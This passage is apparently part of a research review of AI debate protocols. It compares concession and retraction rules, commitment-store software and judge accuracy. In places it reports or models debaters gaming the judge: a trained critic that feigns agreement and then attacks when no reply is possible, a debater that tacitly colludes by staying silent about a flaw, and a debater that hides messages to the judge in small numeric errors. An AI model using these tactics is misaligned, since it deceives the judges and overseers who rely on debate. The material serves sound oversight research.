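When the critic had two turns, it learned to say in the first that the solution appeared correct, then attack it in the second, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The proposer's accuracy still rose, perhaps because a better solution remained its best chance of approval. This was a single training run, but it shows what can happen when the reward depends only on the final verdict and the critic can reverse an early concession without penalty. The tactic would have been harder to use if the critic's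 first statement had gone into a commitment store and the critic had to justify retracting it. Simultaneous closing statements would also have removed the advantage of surprise.

Training the critic to win may be unnecessary. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 without training any models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and up to 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model judged the results. The researchers could then imitate the effect of training by selecting the solutions, critiques or rebuttals that did best with the judge.

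On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge liked best lowered accuracy. The selected solutions were more accurate when the judge also read a critique, but using a critique selected for persuading the judge instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles and reduced it on formal proofs. Arcadia Alignment measured the accuracy of the selected solutions, whereas the table above shows the accuracy of the judge, so the two findings about rebuttals don't necessarily conflict.

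The main experiment had only 28 questions, so it could have missed a modest benefit from rewarding the critic for winning. If there is no such benefit, developers could reward the critic for candour instead and lose little. However, the instructions forbade both debaters to concede, so the experiment can't show whether a critic that sometimes agreed would protect the judge as well as one that never did.

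One of the winning critiques also shows why persuading the judge is a poor measure of a good argument. A program was supposed to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network. For a central point with two neighbours, it gave 6. The critic said the correct answer was 4, and the judge's estimate of the chance that the program was right fell to zero. The program was wrong, but the correct answer is 5, because reaching the first neighbour from the centre takes one step and reaching the other takes four more on average. A candid proposer would have corrected the critic's number and admitted that the program failed anyway, but the instructions did not allow that.

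### When agreement is the safe choice

The collusion that Irving and colleagues feared doesn't require an elaborate set of lies, because one debater only has to keep quiet.

Suppose a debater earns a point if the judge accepts an objection, loses a point if the judge rejects it, and gets nothing for agreeing. Bob knows that Alice is wrong, but the flaw is hard to explain, so he has only a 30% chance of convincing the judge. If he objects, he expects 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4 points. He agrees instead, and training teaches Alice that mistakes of this kind are safe, even though the two of them have no plan or secret signal. Under a zero-sum reward, Bob would have objected, because he would have lost a full point by agreeing.

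Penalising both debaters for confusing the judge can have a similar effect. Suppose Bob has a 50% chance of winning if he keeps quiet about a complicated flaw. If he mentions it, he wins 48% of the time, Alice wins 42%, and the judge is too confused to decide in the other 10%. If an undecided debate counts as half a win for each, mentioning the flaw gives Bob an expected score of 53%. If it counts as a loss for both, his expected score is only 48%, so he does better by keeping quiet.

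Developers could try to make agreement riskier for debaters by checking a sample of agreed answers and penalising both debaters for any that are wrong. To make Bob object in the first example, the expected penalty for agreeing has to exceed 0.4 points. If developers check one agreed answer in twenty, the penalty for each mistake they find must exceed 8 points. Such large and rare penalties would probably make training less stable. They also require answers that are practical to check, and debate is meant for questions whose answers are difficult to check.

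Some researchers think that fears of collusion treat the training process too much like a person. If training rewards each statement only for its immediate effect, a debater has no reason to pass up a point now so that its opponent will hold back later. This is a fair reply to the worry about a deliberate pact, and it may be a reason to reward debaters statement by statement. But it doesn't give Bob a reason to raise his 30% objection, because doing so immediately lowers his expected reward.

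Rising agreement is also ambiguous, because debaters who had become honest and accurate would agree straight away too. One way to check is to insert answers known to be wrong and see whether the critic still objects. And if most debates end after one message, the critic gets little practice at exposing lies.

### When revealing every argument pays

Argumentation theory has an exact answer to the narrower question of when a self-interested debater does best by revealing all its arguments. Iyad Rahwan and Kate Larson studied this in 2008 using mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with finding rules under which self-interested people behave as the designer wants. A procedure is *strategy-proof* if honesty is each participant's best strategy whatever the others do.

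In their setting, each participant has a private set of arguments and can hide some but not invent new ones. A neutral procedure collects the arguments and decides which to accept:

1. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks.
2. It rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks.
3. It accepts any argument whose attackers it has all rejected, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

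Each participant wants the procedure to accept as many of its own arguments as possible. Rahwan and Larson proved that revealing everything is then the best strategy, provided that none of a participant's arguments attacks another of its own, directly or indirectly. An indirect attack is a chain with an odd number of attacks. If Alice's argument attacks Bob's, and Bob's attacks another of Alice's, the chain has two attacks, so her first argument defends her second. If the chain continued with a third attack, her first argument would indirectly attack the argument at the end.

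In a two-sided debate where every argument attacks only the other side, any chain that starts and ends with the same debater has an even number of steps. The condition therefore holds, and neither debater gains by withholding arguments. But this requires the procedure to count every genuine attack and no false ones. A real judge may lose track of a long list of arguments, or penalise a debater for one bad argument among several good ones, and then a debater can do better by leaving some out.

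Honest concession also breaks the condition, because it means revealing an argument against one's own case. Suppose Bob has two arguments that the `largest` function fails on duplicates, but also knows about the test on [4, 4], which defeats them both. If Alice hasn't thought of the test, Bob ends up with two accepted arguments if he hides it and only one if he reveals it. The theorem therefore gives him no reason to reveal it.

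Bob would lose less by conceding if he cared only about the main answer, since his counterexample with negative numbers is enough to win. A reward based on the final verdict can therefore leave a debater free to admit a mistake that its case doesn't depend on. But if Bob got an extra reward for each withdrawal, he could raise bad arguments just to withdraw them.

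## Whether software can keep the record

A rule that puts a price on retraction works only if somebody notices when a debater has retracted something. In a dialogue game this is easy because the players announce each move, but AI debaters usually write prose. After Alice shows that the function works on [4, 4], Bob might write, "Fair enough, duplicates are fine, but you still haven't dealt with [-3, -1]." To update his commitment store, software would have to:

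1. split the sentence into two moves;
2. label them as a concession and a challenge;
3. recognise that "duplicates are fine" contradicts his earlier claim that the function fails on every list with duplicates;
4. remove that claim and add the concession;
5. check that his remaining commitments are consistent.

Small errors add up over a debate. If each update is right 98% of the time, and errors are independent, a debate with 40 updates has about a 45% chance of ending with a correct record.

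### Splitting prose and linking its parts

*Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations* (Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues, 2026) tested the first step on real conversations. Models had to identify the passages that formed part of an argument and which of those passages supported or attacked others. On debates from the BBC programme *Question Time*, one of the best set-ups, Qwen2.5 14B with five worked examples in its prompt, found 64% of the passages that human annotators had marked, even though an overlap of about half counted as a match. It found only 22% of the links between passages, and 44% of the links it proposed were right. On conversations from a collaborative mystery game, it found 8% of the links.

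The models often cut the text into pieces that were too small. They mostly linked neighbouring statements and had difficulty identifying which earlier statement a speaker was answering, particularly when it was several sentences back. When they did find a genuine link, they usually classified it correctly as support or attack. A record needs these links because withdrawing one statement can undermine others that depend on it.

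Software can also misread who disagrees with whom. In *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026), researchers simply asked a model how the arguments in a set of debates were related. Almost 18% of the attacks it reported were between two arguments by the same person. Using the probabilities the model gave to each possible label reduced this share to about 7%. People do sometimes contradict themselves, but some of these cases were clear mistakes, and each mistake would look like a self-contradiction in a commitment store.

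AI debate can avoid much of this difficulty with more structure. Under OpenAI's claim-and-objection rules, debaters write separate subclaims and mark each objection as conceded or challenged, so nobody has to work out which statement a reply is about.

### A platform that keeps commitment stores

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) introduces PERSUASIO, a platform that applies Prakken's rules to ordinary prose. Thirteen students and nine model set-ups took part in 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Of these, 144 were between models, 36 between a person and a model, and 12 between people. The nine set-ups used GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in three versions: the model alone, a team of specialised agents, and a team that could also look up examples from earlier debates.

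After each turn, a model gives every sentence one of Prakken's six labels, using the previous two turns as context. Further prompts then update the stores by checking whether a new claim is already there and whether the speaker has conceded or retracted anything. None of the update steps that Robinson and colleagues describe checks whether a new claim contradicts an old one.

Robinson and colleagues tested the labelling on 60 sentences, ten for each type of move. The three models had macro-F1 scores of about 0.60 to 0.62 out of 1. The researchers attribute the low scores to confusion between *why* and *question*. Leaving out both types raised GPT-4o's score to about 0.75.

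Confusing those two types does little damage to a commitment store, because neither move changes it. But the other four types, *claim*, *since*, *concede* and *retract*, do change it, and a score of 0.75 on them is still low. Some of those errors may be harmless too, because a claim and a reason both add a statement. Missing a retraction is worse, because the store still lists a commitment the debater has given up. The test included only ten retractions, all from debates between models, so it is hard to know how often this would happen.

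The rule of one label per sentence is also a problem because Bob's sentence about duplicates concedes one point and presses another, and a single label can't record both.

Matching claims is also difficult. PERSUASIO uses a model to check whether a new statement is "already in or semantically similar to" the speaker's commitments, and discards it if so. Alice might first say the function is correct for non-negative integers and later say it is correct for all integers. The statements are similar, but only the second is false. If the software treats the second as a repetition, her false claim never enters the store. Two statements make the same claim only if each implies the other, so the software should check for implication in both directions.

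### What the formal ranking measures

Robinson and colleagues ranked the 22 participants in two ways. For the first ranking, people read short excerpts from two debates and chose the more persuasive speaker. Seven people judged each of 1,386 pairs, giving 9,702 judgements. The second ranking used the wins, losses and draws that PERSUASIO recorded. The table shows some of the participants.

| Participant | Rank by readers | Rank by formal results |
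|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, team with look-up | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, team with look-up | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o alone | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral Medium alone | 8 | 2 |
| Human 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Human 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Human 9 | 22 | 10 |

All nine model set-ups placed above every person in the readers' ranking, but a person came first in the formal ranking. According to the paper's text, six people were in the formal top ten, but its table lists five. The two rankings put 38% of participant pairs in opposite orders, compared with an expected 50% if the rankings were unrelated.

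Robinson and colleagues see this as a gap between sounding persuasive and arguing well. But a participant loses in PERSUASIO only by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting its own. If neither does so within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a person is taking part, the debate is a draw. A debater whose case has failed can avoid losing by refusing to admit it, so the formal ranking partly measures unwillingness to concede.

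The researchers acknowledge much of this. Each model decides for itself whether it has made a losing move, and they note that some models may be too deferential and others too stubborn. They chose this design because human debaters also have to recognise when their position has failed. They suggest comparing the results with those of a neutral adjudicator. The prompts may have added to the problem, since they ranked moves by persuasiveness, and the prompt for the agent teams ranked concession and retraction last.

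Prakken's remedy for stubborn players was to work out who is winning from the unanswered attacks. Software could do this only if it knew which statement each reply attacked, and the models tested by Bhargava and colleagues mostly missed these links. Even with those links, PERSUASIO's political topic has no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show whether keeping commitment stores helps a judge find the truth.

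### Debating well without following the structure

A neutral adjudicator would help only if it could follow the debate. De Wynter and Yuan tested this in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) with 51 debates, 38 between a person and a model and 13 between models. In most of them, the model followed a dialogue game descended from Mackenzie's. The original rules were "insufficient for concession", and in early trials the model sometimes challenged every statement its opponent made. The researchers had to limit its questions and add explicit rules for conceding.

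Participants found the model with the rules more persuasive than ChatGPT without them. Five professional annotators then judged the transcripts, including whether each argument gave reasons and whether those reasons were relevant. Their agreement with one another was 0.86, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Four other models did the same task, and their agreement with the annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6 on individual questions. The best model averaged about 0.3. The models often labelled an argument as giving no reasons when the annotators had found some, so a record based on those labels would have left out premises.

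The models' verdicts were also inconsistent with their own scores. On average, models chose the side they had scored higher as the winner 55% of the time, compared with 73% for people.

De Wynter and Yuan conclude that the models did not understand the debates. This goes further than the evidence, because some of the topics were matters of taste, such as whether cats are better than dogs, and the annotators' agreement score on who had won was only 0.41. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are also old by late-2026 standards. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that a model can keep an accurate record of a debate just because it can take part in one.

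### Finding contradictions

Even a complete record helps only if someone notices when two entries conflict. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026), GPT-4o looked for contradictions in documents that had at most one self-contradictory sentence. It flagged about 79% of the documents that contained a contradiction and about 30% of those that didn't. If it flagged debate transcripts at the same rates, and one transcript in ten contained a contradiction, only about 23% of its warnings would be correct, and a judge who acted on every warning would mostly punish consistent debaters.

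Software can check consistency more exactly by translating statements into logic and using a program called a solver to determine whether they could all be true together. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, applied this check to a model's answers to related questions about the same case and had the system repair any conflicts. The answers' consistency score rose from 0.56 to 0.94, with no loss of accuracy on individual questions. In a debate, the software should report a conflict but leave the repair to the debater, since choosing which statement to give up is a substantive move.

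A solver can't correct a bad translation. In *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs* (2026), a solver working with GPT-4o reached 75.9% accuracy on conversations in which an assistant uses a database to carry out a task. Arguments in ordinary prose are probably harder to translate than these conversations.

The software must also distinguish a contradiction from an open change of mind. *SKG-Eval* (2026) describes a system that tracks claims across a long conversation and doesn't count a change as inconsistent if the user has authorised it. The benchmark had only six specially written conversations, so this is an early test of the idea. A debate has no user to authorise changes, but the protocol could treat an explicit retraction the same way. Otherwise, a debater that openly corrected itself would receive the same warning as one that tried to hide the change.

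### Consequences a debater never stated

Sometimes statements that are harmless individually contradict each other when combined. Prakken gives the example of a witness who says the suspect was at home with him that day. Under questioning, the witness agrees that he is a student and that it was the summer holiday. The prosecutor then asks whether all students are away during the summer holiday. The witness never said he was away, but his answers suggest that he was.

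Binding debaters to everything their commitments imply would be too strict. Anyone who accepted the axioms of arithmetic would be committed to theorems that nobody has proved. In classical logic, a contradiction also implies every statement, so a debater with one small inconsistency in their commitments would be committed to everything.

Mackenzie's system uses a narrower notion of *immediate consequence*. If a player accepts *p*, "if *p* then *q*" and "if *q* then *r*", the commitments immediately imply *q* but not *r*. If the player challenges *q* anyway, the opponent can demand that the player either accept *q* or retract one of the commitments that imply it. The opponent can still reach *r*, but must first get the player to accept *q*, so each step is visible.

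This suggests a workable rule for AI debate, that a consequence binds a debater only after the opponent has stated it and the debater has had a chance to reject a premise. Caminada's *A formal account of Socratic-style argumentation* studies arguments of this kind, which start from the other side's own claims and derive an absurd conclusion.

The rule needs an exception for arguments with hidden flaws. A debater that knows one of the premises is false, but not which, should be able to record that they can't all be true, as the estimator does in prover-estimator debate.

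Unstated premises are harder still. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026), researchers ask a model to suggest premises that an argument takes for granted. Alice argues that her function is correct because the loop replaces `best` whenever it meets a larger number. At least two premises would fill the gap:

- `best` starts no higher than the largest number in any list;
- every list contains only non-negative integers.

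The first premise is false because `best` starts at 0. The second would narrow her claim to one that is true. Software that entered either premise in her store would settle the dispute for her. It could instead show her both and let her choose the one she meant.

Prakken reports that Mackenzie, and Walton and Krabbe, avoid the guess in another way, by committing someone who gives an incomplete argument only to the statement that *if* the premises are true, the conclusion is true. Bob can attack that statement with [-3, -1] without first finding out what Alice had in mind.

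### Clarifications that withdraw something

Alice's later remark that she meant non-negative integers all along is hard to classify because she presents it as an explanation. In PERSUASIO's agent teams, the component that writes retractions has instructions to withdraw or clarify earlier commitments, so withdrawals and clarifications get the same label.

*RankJudge* (2026) includes a recipe for subtle self-contradictions to test AI judges. An assistant first calls something the "primary factor" and later calls it "one of several factors", without repeating the earlier wording. The second statement doesn't explicitly deny the first, so a reader has to compare them to notice the retreat, and a detector that looks for words such as "I withdraw" would miss it. According to *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026), earlier research on contradictions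 did not specifically cover users who depart from a still-valid request without signalling a change.

A useful test is whether any case would refute the old statement but not the new one. The list [-3, -1] refutes "correct for every list of integers" but not "correct for every list of non-negative integers". Alice has therefore withdrawn something, unless she can show that her original words already had the narrower meaning. Questioning a saved copy of her about those words could provide evidence of what they meant.

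The test detects a change in the claim but not a dishonest motive. Honest debaters, too, notice ambiguities only when someone objects. The fairest response is probably to record the new wording as a retraction of the old, let the debater continue, and have the judge decide whether the narrower claim still answers the question.

### Who should decide what goes in the record

Neither debater can safely control the record. Alice would gain by denying that she had retracted anything, and Bob would gain by exaggerating what she had conceded. A neutral model would have neither incentive, but de Wynter and Yuan's results suggest that it could make many mistakes. Asking the judge to approve every entry would use up the time that debate is supposed to save.

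A better arrangement would have each debater label its own moves and a separate model flag possible errors. The judge would then rule only on entries that the debaters dispute and that could change the verdict. A precedent is the Pleadings Game, Thomas Gordon's model of civil legal procedure, which Prakken describes. The two parties settle what they can through concessions, and the game lists the remaining issues for a court to decide.

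The judge also needs a way to undo a bad entry. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a record for AI agents in which a revision adds a new entry and leaves the old one in place. Chang and Chang have not yet tested the design's performance. In a debate, each entry could also quote the sentence it came from, so the judge could check a disputed concession without rereading the transcript.

These precautions matter most when an entry can end the debate. Suppose software mistakes an ordinary sentence for a concession of the whole question 1% of the time, and each debater writes 20 sentences. Such mistakes would then end about 33% of debates. If they affect both sides equally, an honest debater that would otherwise always win would lose about one debate in six.

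Software that mistakes a small admission for a concession of the whole question may not affect both sides equally. A debater that often writes "you're right about that, but" gives the software more chances to make this mistake than one that never grants anything. Training on the resulting verdicts would teach debaters to stop admitting small errors, even if the written rules allowed such admissions. Asking a debater to confirm that it means to concede the whole question would prevent most of these losses. Software that overlooks a concession does less harm, because the opponent has a strong incentive to point it out.

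## Concession rules compared

Even if software recorded every concession correctly, a rule that lets a concession decide the debate would sometimes produce the wrong verdict, because debaters also concede when they are right. Whether this rule helps depends on how often they do that and how accurately the judge would decide without it. The simple model below, which does not come from any published study, compares the two.

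### When a binding concession helps

Suppose one debater is right and the other is wrong. The wrong debater concedes the whole question with probability *r* and the right one with probability *w*, and neither decision affects the other. If only one debater concedes, the concession is *binding* and the other debater wins. If both concede or neither does, the judge decides and is right with probability *q*.

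| Who concedes | Probability | If *r* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wrong debater | *r*(1 − *w*) | 40% | Right |
| Only the right debater | *w*(1 − *r*) | 10% | Wrong |
| Both | *rw* | 10% | Right with probability *q* |
| Neither | (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*) | 40% | Right with probability *q* |

Adding up the right verdicts gives an accuracy of

*r*(1 − *w*) + *q* × [(1 − *r*)(1 − *w*) + *rw*].

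If nobody could concede, accuracy would be *q*. The binding rule does better exactly when

*r*(1 − *w*) / [*w*(1 − *r*)] > *q* / (1 − *q*).

The left side is the number of lone concessions by wrong debaters for each one by a right debater. The right side is the number of right verdicts the judge gives for each wrong one. So the rule helps if a lone concession is a better guide to the truth than the judge is. (Disagreement Resolution has to meet the same condition, with agreements in place of concessions.)

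With the rates in the table, a lone concession comes from the wrong debater four times out of five. The rule raises the accuracy of a judge who is right 60% of the time to 70%, makes no difference to a judge at 80%, and lowers the accuracy of a judge at 90% to 85%. It harms a good judge even though these debaters concede two and a half times as often when they are wrong as when they are right.

Giving debaters more chances to concede makes the judge matter less. If the debate continues until exactly one debater concedes, and their concession rates stay the same, accuracy becomes 80% for every judge.

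### What the switching rates imply

The counts of switched answers in the study by Jiang and colleagues allow a rough test of real models, though they cover only turns that began with the two models disagreeing. The table below gives each model's rates per turn and the ratio on the left side of the condition. The last column shows how accurate a judge can be before a binding rule starts to do harm.

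| Model | *r* | *w* | Ratio | Break-even judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 86% | 1.04 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 44% | 1.19 | 54% |
| GLM-4.6 | 69% | 59% | 1.53 | 60% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 27% | 2.48 | 71% |

GPT-4o's switches were almost unrelated to which side was right, so a binding rule would lower a judge's accuracy from 60% to about 58%, while Kimi's switches would raise it to about 65%. But for a judge who is right 88% of the time, as people were in the story debates, the rule would help only if the ratio were above 7.3, so it would lower accuracy with any of the four models.

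Each row describes a debate between two copies of the same model, but the researchers did not run these debates. In a mixed pair such as GPT-4o and Claude, the model that concedes less often has an advantage unrelated to the question. If the two models concede independently at these rates, then when only one concedes, it is GPT-4o 89% of the time when Claude is right and 87% of the time when GPT-4o is right. A binding rule would have given Claude the win in nearly all of these cases. Jiang and colleagues also note that Claude dominates this pair because GPT-4o changes its answer so easily.

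These percentages are only a guide. They pool all turns, so long discussions count more than short ones, and the questions that take longest to settle are probably the hardest. The models may also have behaved differently on different sets of questions. Nobody had trained them to win, and zero-sum training would push both rates towards zero, where a binding rule does no harm because nobody uses it.

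The assumption of independence matters more, because a misleading argument may persuade both the debater and the judge. Take the 60% judge again, with *r* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.2. Suppose the wrong debater concedes only in debates the judge would have got right, and the right debater concedes only in debates the judge would have got wrong. Accuracy then stays at 60%, whereas the same two rates would raise it to 70% under independence.

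Real models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, so the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The study did not include debaters, but a debater and a judge built on similar models could also share errors.

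### Treating a concession as evidence

A judge can avoid the loss from a binding rule by weighing the concession against the arguments. Suppose the judge has read the debate and thinks there is a 90% chance that Alice is right, or odds of 9 to 1. Alice then concedes and Bob does not. If lone concessions come from the wrong debater four times as often as from the right one, the odds fall to 9 to 4, or 69%. The judge should still choose Alice. A judge who began at 60% would end up at 27% and should choose Bob.

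A judge who is right 90% of the time ignores a lone concession and stays at 90%, while one who is right 60% of the time follows it and reaches 70%. Each judge does as well as they would under whichever rule is better for them, no concession or binding concession.

A judge whose confidence varies can do better by following a lone concession only when it is unsure than it would with no concessions or with binding ones. Suppose the judge is 95% accurate in half of all debates and 55% accurate in the other half, and can tell which kind each one is. Its average accuracy is 75% without concessions, 77.5% with binding concessions, and about 81% if it follows a lone concession only in the harder half.

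This works only if the judge roughly knows the rates. A judge with 90% accuracy who thinks the ratio is 10 when it is really 4 will follow every lone concession and fall to 85% accuracy, the same as under the binding rule.

Developers could estimate the rates from questions whose answers they know. Elasky and colleagues recommend a similar audit before deployment, to check whether a critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge does. But a small audit leaves a lot of uncertainty. If wrong debaters conceded in 50 of 100 debates and right debaters in 20, the estimated ratio would be 4, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.1 to 7.5. The break-even judge could then be anywhere from 68% to 88% accurate. The rates may also differ on questions too hard for anyone to have labelled.

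Not every judge will weigh a concession, even when allowed to. The judge in Disagreement Resolution could override an agreed answer but almost never did. The judges that Elasky and colleagues studied varied widely in how often they showed signs of checking. In the three pairs where the critic helped, 78% to 100% of the judge's correct verdicts showed such signs, with or without a critic. For the smallest judge, Qwen3 4B, the share fell from 61–67% without a critic to 25–53% with one. A judge like that may in practice treat a concession as binding even when it is intended as evidence.

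The rules by Barnes and colleagues mix the two approaches. Claims that both debaters accept are binding, but a conceded objection is only evidence, because the judge assumes only that the objection would *more likely than not* have seemed valid if the debaters had argued about it.

### Checking what nobody disputes

Some formal protocols treat silence as a binding concession. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate one from Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2024). Alice works through a long computation that may include human judgements, and at each step she states the probability that the next bit is 1. Bob can stop her at any step, and the judge then estimates the probability at that step by repeated sampling. Bob wins if Alice was off by more than a set amount. If he never stops her, the judge accepts her final bit without checking anything.

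Bob's silence is informative here because the theory assumes he has enough computing power to check each step and is rewarded for catching an error. It would be much less informative if Bob shared Alice's mistake or conceded easily.

Small errors can also pass unchallenged. Holland and colleagues show that Alice can misstate each number slightly without affecting her chance of winning, and use these errors to tell the judge something unrelated to the question. Over many rounds, she can convey a substantial amount of information this way. Their partial remedy is to look for a persistent bias across several rounds, which makes more work for the judge. A record of commitments could allow a similar check in ordinary debates, where a series of small concessions might matter more than any one of them.

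The judge could also check a random sample of the agreed claims. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) works out when random checks are likely to succeed. In its example, a claim counts as true if most published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least one-sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counts in her favour. A paper picked at random from her list will expose her at least one time in four, and ten independent picks will do so about 94% of the time.

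If Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn the majority, and a random pick might find that error only one time in fifty. Li and colleagues address this by letting Bob win if he shows that Alice's argument depends too much on individual claims. Otherwise, he picks a claim at random, with probabilities chosen to suit the argument, and the debate continues on that claim.

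Li and colleagues prove that following the rules honestly is then the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. This guarantee holds for each question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. But Bob is likely to catch Alice only if the debate runs many times, and deeper debates need many more runs, as they do in prover-estimator debate. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking for verdicts.

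In their protocol, Bob chooses what to examine, but a judge could draw claims in the same way from a list both debaters accept. This would suit a claim supported by many separate studies, but not a ten-thousand-line program in which every line has to be right, because checking one random line would find a single bad line only once in ten thousand times.

The judge also needs a test that the debaters did not supply. In 35% to 70% of the cases where judges accepted a wrong program in the coding experiments by Elasky and colleagues, depending on the pair of models, the judges had run only tests that a debater had mentioned.

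### The largest-number dispute under five rules

The example of the `largest` function shows how the rules differ in practice. Bob still has his valid counterexample, [-3, -1], but Alice has refuted his point about duplicates and now says that she only ever meant non-negative integers. The five rules are:

- **No concession:** neither debater may accept anything the other says.
- **Any retraction loses:** a debater who withdraws any claim loses the debate.
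- **Free retraction:** debaters may withdraw or change claims at no cost.
- **Recorded retraction:** debaters may withdraw claims, but the record also removes whatever depended on them and shows the judge the change.
- **Concession as evidence:** a concession settles nothing by itself. The judge weighs it and checks a random sample of the claims that both sides accept.

If nobody may concede, Bob has to defend his point about duplicates or stop mentioning it. His counterexample is valid either way, and the judge can reach the right verdict by running it. Alice cannot admit that the function is wrong, but she can present her new meaning as an explanation of her answer. The judge then has to notice that the question was about all integers. A debater trained under this rule would keep every dispute going, because each one gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Most experiments with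 assigned sides have used a milder version, which fixes each debater's main answer but lets them quietly drop a bad argument.

If a debater loses by retracting any claim, the verdict may depend on who makes the first mistake. Bob loses if he admits his mistake, even though his answer is right, and Alice loses if the judge recognises her new meaning as a retraction. An honest debater that makes 20 claims, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, will make at least one mistake in about a third of debates, and must then defend a falsehood or lose. A debater trained to win under this rule would keep its own claims vague and draw its opponent into side issues. The rule is harsher than the one Irving and colleagues proposed, and their digit experiment tested only commitment to a main answer.

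Free retraction lets Bob correct himself, but it also lets Alice narrow her claim after every counterexample until it is true but no longer answers the question. A debater trained under this rule would make many claims and keep whichever ones survived. The danger is greatest if the judge sees only the final version. In Disagreement Resolution, the judge's prompt left out the lists of conflicts that the models had drawn up in each turn. Including them would be an easy way to test whether such a record helps. The models chose from a fixed list of answers, so the study could not show what happens when a debater redefines a claim.

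Under recorded retraction, Bob withdraws the point about duplicates and keeps his counterexample, because neither depends on the other. Alice's new wording goes on the record as a withdrawal of her main claim. Under Krabbe's rules, she therefore loses at least part of the debate unless she can show that her words had the narrower meaning from the start.

However, removing dependent claims can also remove a valid point. Suppose Bob had also said that the function fails on [-3, -3] because of the duplicates. It does fail on that list, but because the numbers are negative. When he withdrew the point about duplicates, the rule would remove the valid counterexample along with the bad explanation, and he would have to enter it again with a better reason. Alice could exploit this by exaggerating how much of Bob's case depended on his mistake. A debater trained to win would also present its own claims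 as independent, so that withdrawing one never removed another. PERSUASIO keeps commitment stores and Krabbe worked out rules for dependent reasons, but no published experiment seems to have measured whether the full rule makes judges more accurate.

If a concession is evidence, the judge can infer from Bob's admission that the function probably handles duplicates correctly, and running it on [4, 4] supports this. The admission isn't evidence about how the function handles [-3, -1]. Alice's change of meaning is evidence that her original claim was false, but it is weak evidence if honest debaters also often need to clarify their words.

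This rule offers the most protection when Bob gives in and accepts that the function is correct. The judge may then test the agreed claim, but random tests alone could easily miss the error. If the judge tries a list of five integers, each equally likely to be positive or negative, the function fails only when all five are negative, or about 3% of the time. The record still contains a much better test, [-3, -1], which nobody refuted. A judge should therefore start with any objection that a debater dropped before it was answered, and use random checks for the rest.

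A debater trained under this rule would hide a false claim among many true ones. If the debaters agree on 20 claims and the judge checks two at random, the judge will miss a single false claim 90% of the time. The debater might also admit trivial mistakes to appear candid, which would change the rates the judge relies on. Nobody appears to have tested the complete rule, although proofs by Li and colleagues support random checks for some kinds of argument.

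| Rule | Bob's honest mistake | Alice's redefinition | What training to win would encourage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concession | He defends it or goes quiet | She can call it an explanation | Prolonging every dispute | Tested for main answers, with and without training |
| Any retraction loses | Admitting it loses him the debate | It loses her the debate if the judge notices | Vague claims and no admissions | Tested only for commitment to a main answer |
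| Free retraction | He drops it at no cost | She can narrow her claim repeatedly | Making many claims and keeping the survivors | Tested for main answers from a fixed list, without training |
| Recorded retraction | He drops it and keeps the counterexample | It counts as withdrawing her main claim | Hiding how claims depend on each other | Proposal, though some parts exist |
| Concession as evidence | It counts against that point only | It lowers confidence in her original claim | Hiding a false claim among true ones | Proposal, with some theory behind the random checks |
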